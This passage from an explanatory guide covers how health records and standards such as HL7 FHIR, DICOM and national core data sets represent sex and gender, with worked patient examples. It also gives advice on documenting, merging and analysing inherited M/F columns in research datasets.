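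Each element can be absent or appear several times, with dates and comments. A patient's record can therefore list two gender identities at once, or add a new one without overwriting the old.

The clinical parameter can be female, male or "specified", where "specified" means that neither the female nor the male pattern fits without further information. McClure and colleagues prefer "specified" to "other" because it is more explicit and less stigmatising. After discussions with intersex people, the project left "intersex" off the list because the word reveals too much and can lead readers to assume more than it means. An intersex patient might be "specified" overall but "female" for a particular test.

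Patient 5's record could look like this:

| Element | Entry | Source or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sex or gender | F | Birth certificate |
| Recorded sex or gender | M | Driving licence |
| Gender identity | Man, since age 30 | His own answer |
| Pronouns | He/him | His own answer |
| Clinical parameter, whole patient | Specified | Neither pattern fits throughout |
| Clinical parameter, cervical screening | Female | He has a cervix |
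| Clinical parameter, red blood cell count | Male | His testosterone is in the usual male range |
| Clinical parameter, kidney estimate | Specified | Comment: "On testosterone. Calculate both values or measure cystatin C." |

Suppose his doctor orders a blood count and a kidney test on the day his screening invitation is due. The screening program reads the parameter for screening and sends the invitation, using his chosen name. The laboratory compares his blood count with the male range. The kidney program finds "specified", which has no coefficient in the equation, so it should stop and show the comment to a person. For such cases, HL7 advises using a default that is safe for both sexes, discussing the options with the patient, or reading the comments and supporting evidence before going ahead.

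The design handles every row that the single letter got wrong, but it requires much more work because somebody has to set each parameter and revise it when the patient's treatment changes. As the kidney studies showed, the right setting isn't always known. The parameter still has only two ordinary values, so in a sense the model still uses a binary, but applies it to each test instead of to the patient. That is an improvement because a clinician can choose a different value for the next test. Where two values are too crude, HL7 suggests recording the organ itself.

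Researchers could also misuse the new fields. HL7 warns against dividing a study's patients by the whole-patient parameter without considering whom it might misclassify. Like "other", "specified" is not a third sex, since it could group patient 5 with an intersex woman whose body works quite differently. HL7 also says that a hospital may need two linked records for the same person if an American insurer's marker differs from the hospital's. A researcher who overlooked the link would count that patient twice.

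### How far hospitals and standards have got

By late 2026 the model existed mainly in technical standards, and even there its parts were at different stages of development. HL7 rates the parts of its exchange standard, FHIR, on a maturity scale that runs up to 5. In HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* (2025), the gender identity element was at level 2 and in trial use. In HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* (2026), published in May, the clinical parameter was still a draft at level 1, although it now has a place to state the clinical use each value is meant for.

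Medical imaging has gone further. Scanner software uses sex to calculate radiation dose and how much tracer the body has taken up, and until recently the imaging standard, DICOM, had one compulsory field for it. DICOM's *Supplement 233 Patient Model Gender Enhancements* (2025), finalized in April, added separate fields for gender identity and the clinical parameter. DICOM (2026) makes all of them optional. One of its worked examples is a patient whose old sex field is F and whose gender identity is male.

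Of the national standards described here, Australia's go furthest. HL7 Australia published version 2.0.0 of its *AU Core Implementation Guide* for trial use on 28 January 2026. The guide requires conforming software to be able to handle a gender identity field, though this doesn't mean that clinics fill it in. HL7 Australia's *AU eRequesting Implementation Guide* adds the clinical parameter to requests for diagnostic tests.

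The United States has reversed some of its progress in recording sex and gender. TechTarget reported that the country's national list of core health data had gained the clinical parameter. After President Trump's order on sex, the health department's technology office (ASTP) revised its *United States Core Data for Interoperability Draft Version 6* (2025), removing or changing the parameter, gender identity, pronouns and name to use. ASTP's *United States Core Data for Interoperability Version 7* (2026), published in July, retains a single "Sex" element, with codes for female and male. Developers can still exchange the other information. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* retires the American gender identity field but refers them to the international one.

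### Collecting finely and merging later

A nested taxonomy lets a hospital keep detailed answers and merge them only for a particular analysis. In the eight-patient table from the beginning, patients 1 and 7 have Bangladeshi families and patient 4 has a Korean one. The hospital could store those answers and let each study group them differently:

| Stored answer | Patients | Comparison with national figures | Diabetes study |
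|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi | 1, 7 | Asian | South Asian |
| Korean | 4 | Asian | East Asian |
| White | 2, 5, 8 | White | White |
| Black | 3 | Black | Black |
| Other | 6 | Other | Left out |

Let f(p) be the detailed answer of patient p, and let m be the rule that turns each detailed answer into a broad category. The analyst uses

c(p) = m(f(p)).

The rule m can't be reversed. Two of the three Asian patients have diabetes, but a reader with only the merged column can't tell that they are one of the two Bangladeshi patients and the only Korean patient. Even if the reader knows that "Asian" combines Bangladeshi and Korean patients, there are 2³ = 8 ways to assign the three people to those two groups.

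To make the merger reversible, the hospital must therefore store each patient's original answer along with the rule, keeping the patient's own words if the form had a write-in space. It also needs a patient number that links the merged file to the original, the date and version of each rule, the options the form offered at the time, and the reason for any blank. The list of options matters because "Asian" means something different when the form also offered "Bangladeshi". If the original answers are too sensitive to release, the hospital can keep them and run a new merger when a researcher asks for one.

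This arrangement makes disagreements about categories easier to test. Someone who disagrees with Movva and colleagues' decision to class Brazilian patients as White could use the detailed answers to reclassify them by changing one line of the rule, then see whether the result changes.

Nesting works less well for gender, because a detailed category can be merged safely only if it lies entirely inside a broad one, and "non-binary" lies inside neither "women" nor "men". A two-group analysis has to exclude patient 6, use another attribute such as sex recorded at birth, or assign the patient to a group by some arbitrary rule, as Statistics Canada does in its tables for small areas. The analyst should report this choice as an assumption, because it does more than merge categories.

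Flexible merging also makes it easier to mislead readers, even by accident. An analyst can try several groupings and publish the one in which a disparity disappears, as the lender with the convenient age bands could have done. Zhao and colleagues suggest that curators publicly register their plans and the reasons for them before they collect data. Analysts could similarly guard against selective grouping by registering the merging rule before anyone sees the results.

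### What to publish with the data

Zhao and colleagues also advise curators to report both how they would ideally have collected the data and how they actually did. For the hospital's table, the note might read: "Ideal: sex recorded at birth, gender identity with a write-in space, and organs relevant to the study. Actual: M or F from the registration system, which accepted no other value." This is more useful than a general apology because the next team learns what to ask for and the hospital gets a specific complaint to answer.

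They also advise designing the taxonomy so that it can grow. They cite OpenImages, a collection of labelled photographs to which researchers added new demographic labels after its release. They favour keeping different kinds of label side by side, such as how people describe themselves and how others judge them. For a medical table, this means adding columns instead of changing the meaning of old codes. A column called "is_male" that accepts only true or false is about the worst starting point, because it cannot record a third value or even "unknown".

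Albert and Delano ask that a paper state where the sex or gender variable came from, who filled it in, whether the options changed during the study and how the analysis dealt with any change. Researchers should also say what they don't know and discuss how it might affect the results. They write that sex "is more like 'family history' than it is like 'age'", so it needs explaining even though it is listed with the demographics. They recommend asking a clinician who has used the system, because staff may use fields in unexpected ways. Some hospitals, for example, keep pronouns or phone numbers in the preferred-name field.

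A paper should also include the code list, because the column heading doesn't show what each code means. Lau and colleagues surveyed Canadian systems and found lists in which "undifferentiated" applied only to stillbirths. A researcher who took that code to mean "intersex" would draw a badly wrong conclusion.

STANDING Together covers health datasets more broadly, with 29 recommendations for the people who document datasets and those who use them. Curators should explain how they categorised people and which groups are missing or poorly represented. Users should decide in advance which groups a model might harm, then report its performance for each group or state that the data can't support the comparison. For a dataset with two sexes, following this advice would at least document the absence of non-binary patients.

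### Working with an old M or F column

A researcher who inherits such a column can start by renaming it "sex_or_gender_as_recorded", which is clumsy but implies less than "biological_sex" or "gender_identity". Its description could read "M or F from hospital registration, 2015 to 2024. Source document unknown. Does not establish anatomy, hormone levels or gender identity." The researcher should keep the original name and codes in the documentation so others can match the files.

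The claims should then match what the column records. Finding 80% of cases among patients recorded as F does not show that a model works equally well for all genders. Claims about sex differences need particular care. Albert and Delano warn against concluding that a treatment affects the sexes differently because its effect is statistically significant in only one. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points in patients marked M and 3 in those marked F, with a margin of error of 4 points for each. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between the two is 2 points, with a margin of error of almost 6, so the study has found no clear difference.

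It is also possible to test how much wrong entries could matter without knowing which entries are wrong. Suppose that a model finds 360 of 400 cases among patients marked M (90%) and 320 of 400 among those marked F (80%), and that two entries in each group belong in the other. Two extreme cases show how far the true gap could be from the recorded 10 points:

| Assumption about the four wrong entries | Corrected M | Corrected F | Gap |
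|---|---|---|---|
| The model found the two wrongly marked F and missed the two wrongly marked M | 362/400 = 90.5% | 318/400 = 79.5% | 11 points |
| The model missed the two wrongly marked F and found the two wrongly marked M | 358/400 = 89.5% | 322/400 = 80.5% | 9 points |

The model works worse for women under either assumption. If the recorded gap were half a point, the same four entries could reverse it, and the researcher should not report a difference. The number of wrong entries is a guess, so it makes sense to increase it until the conclusion no longer holds and publish the number at which that happens.

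The test protects a comparison between two large groups. Neither it nor any other analysis of the column can show how well the model works for trans or non-binary patients. The rest of the record can sometimes help with a narrower question. For example, if a study needs to know who has a uterus, operation codes may identify many of the patients who have had a hysterectomy.

### What needs a hospital or a standards body

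Researchers can't supply answers that nobody collected. Only the hospital, or someone it authorises, can ask patient 6 again, find out which document patient 5 showed at the desk, or train staff to ask in private. The hospital also decides who may see the answers, which matters more as the record becomes more detailed. It should date every change to the form, because a researcher can't work out years later when each change was made.

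Standards bodies control which information is kept when a record moves between systems. If the receiving database has only one field for sex or gender, a hospital's separate fields will be reduced to a single letter, as happened when patient 5's record was converted from FHIR to OMOP. Standards bodies can require transferred records to include the source of each value, and can stop converting values of unknown origin into "sex at birth". HL7 advises organisations that still exchange FHIR's old gender field to agree on what they mean by it.

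Some of this can be done without asking patients anything. Under HL7 Australia's *AU Core Implementation Guide*, software must treat the value in the old gender field as a recorded sex or gender, in the Gender Harmony sense. Anyone who receives an M should therefore not read it as anatomy or identity, though the rule doesn't identify where a particular M came from. A researcher can make the same clarification for one dataset by renaming the column.
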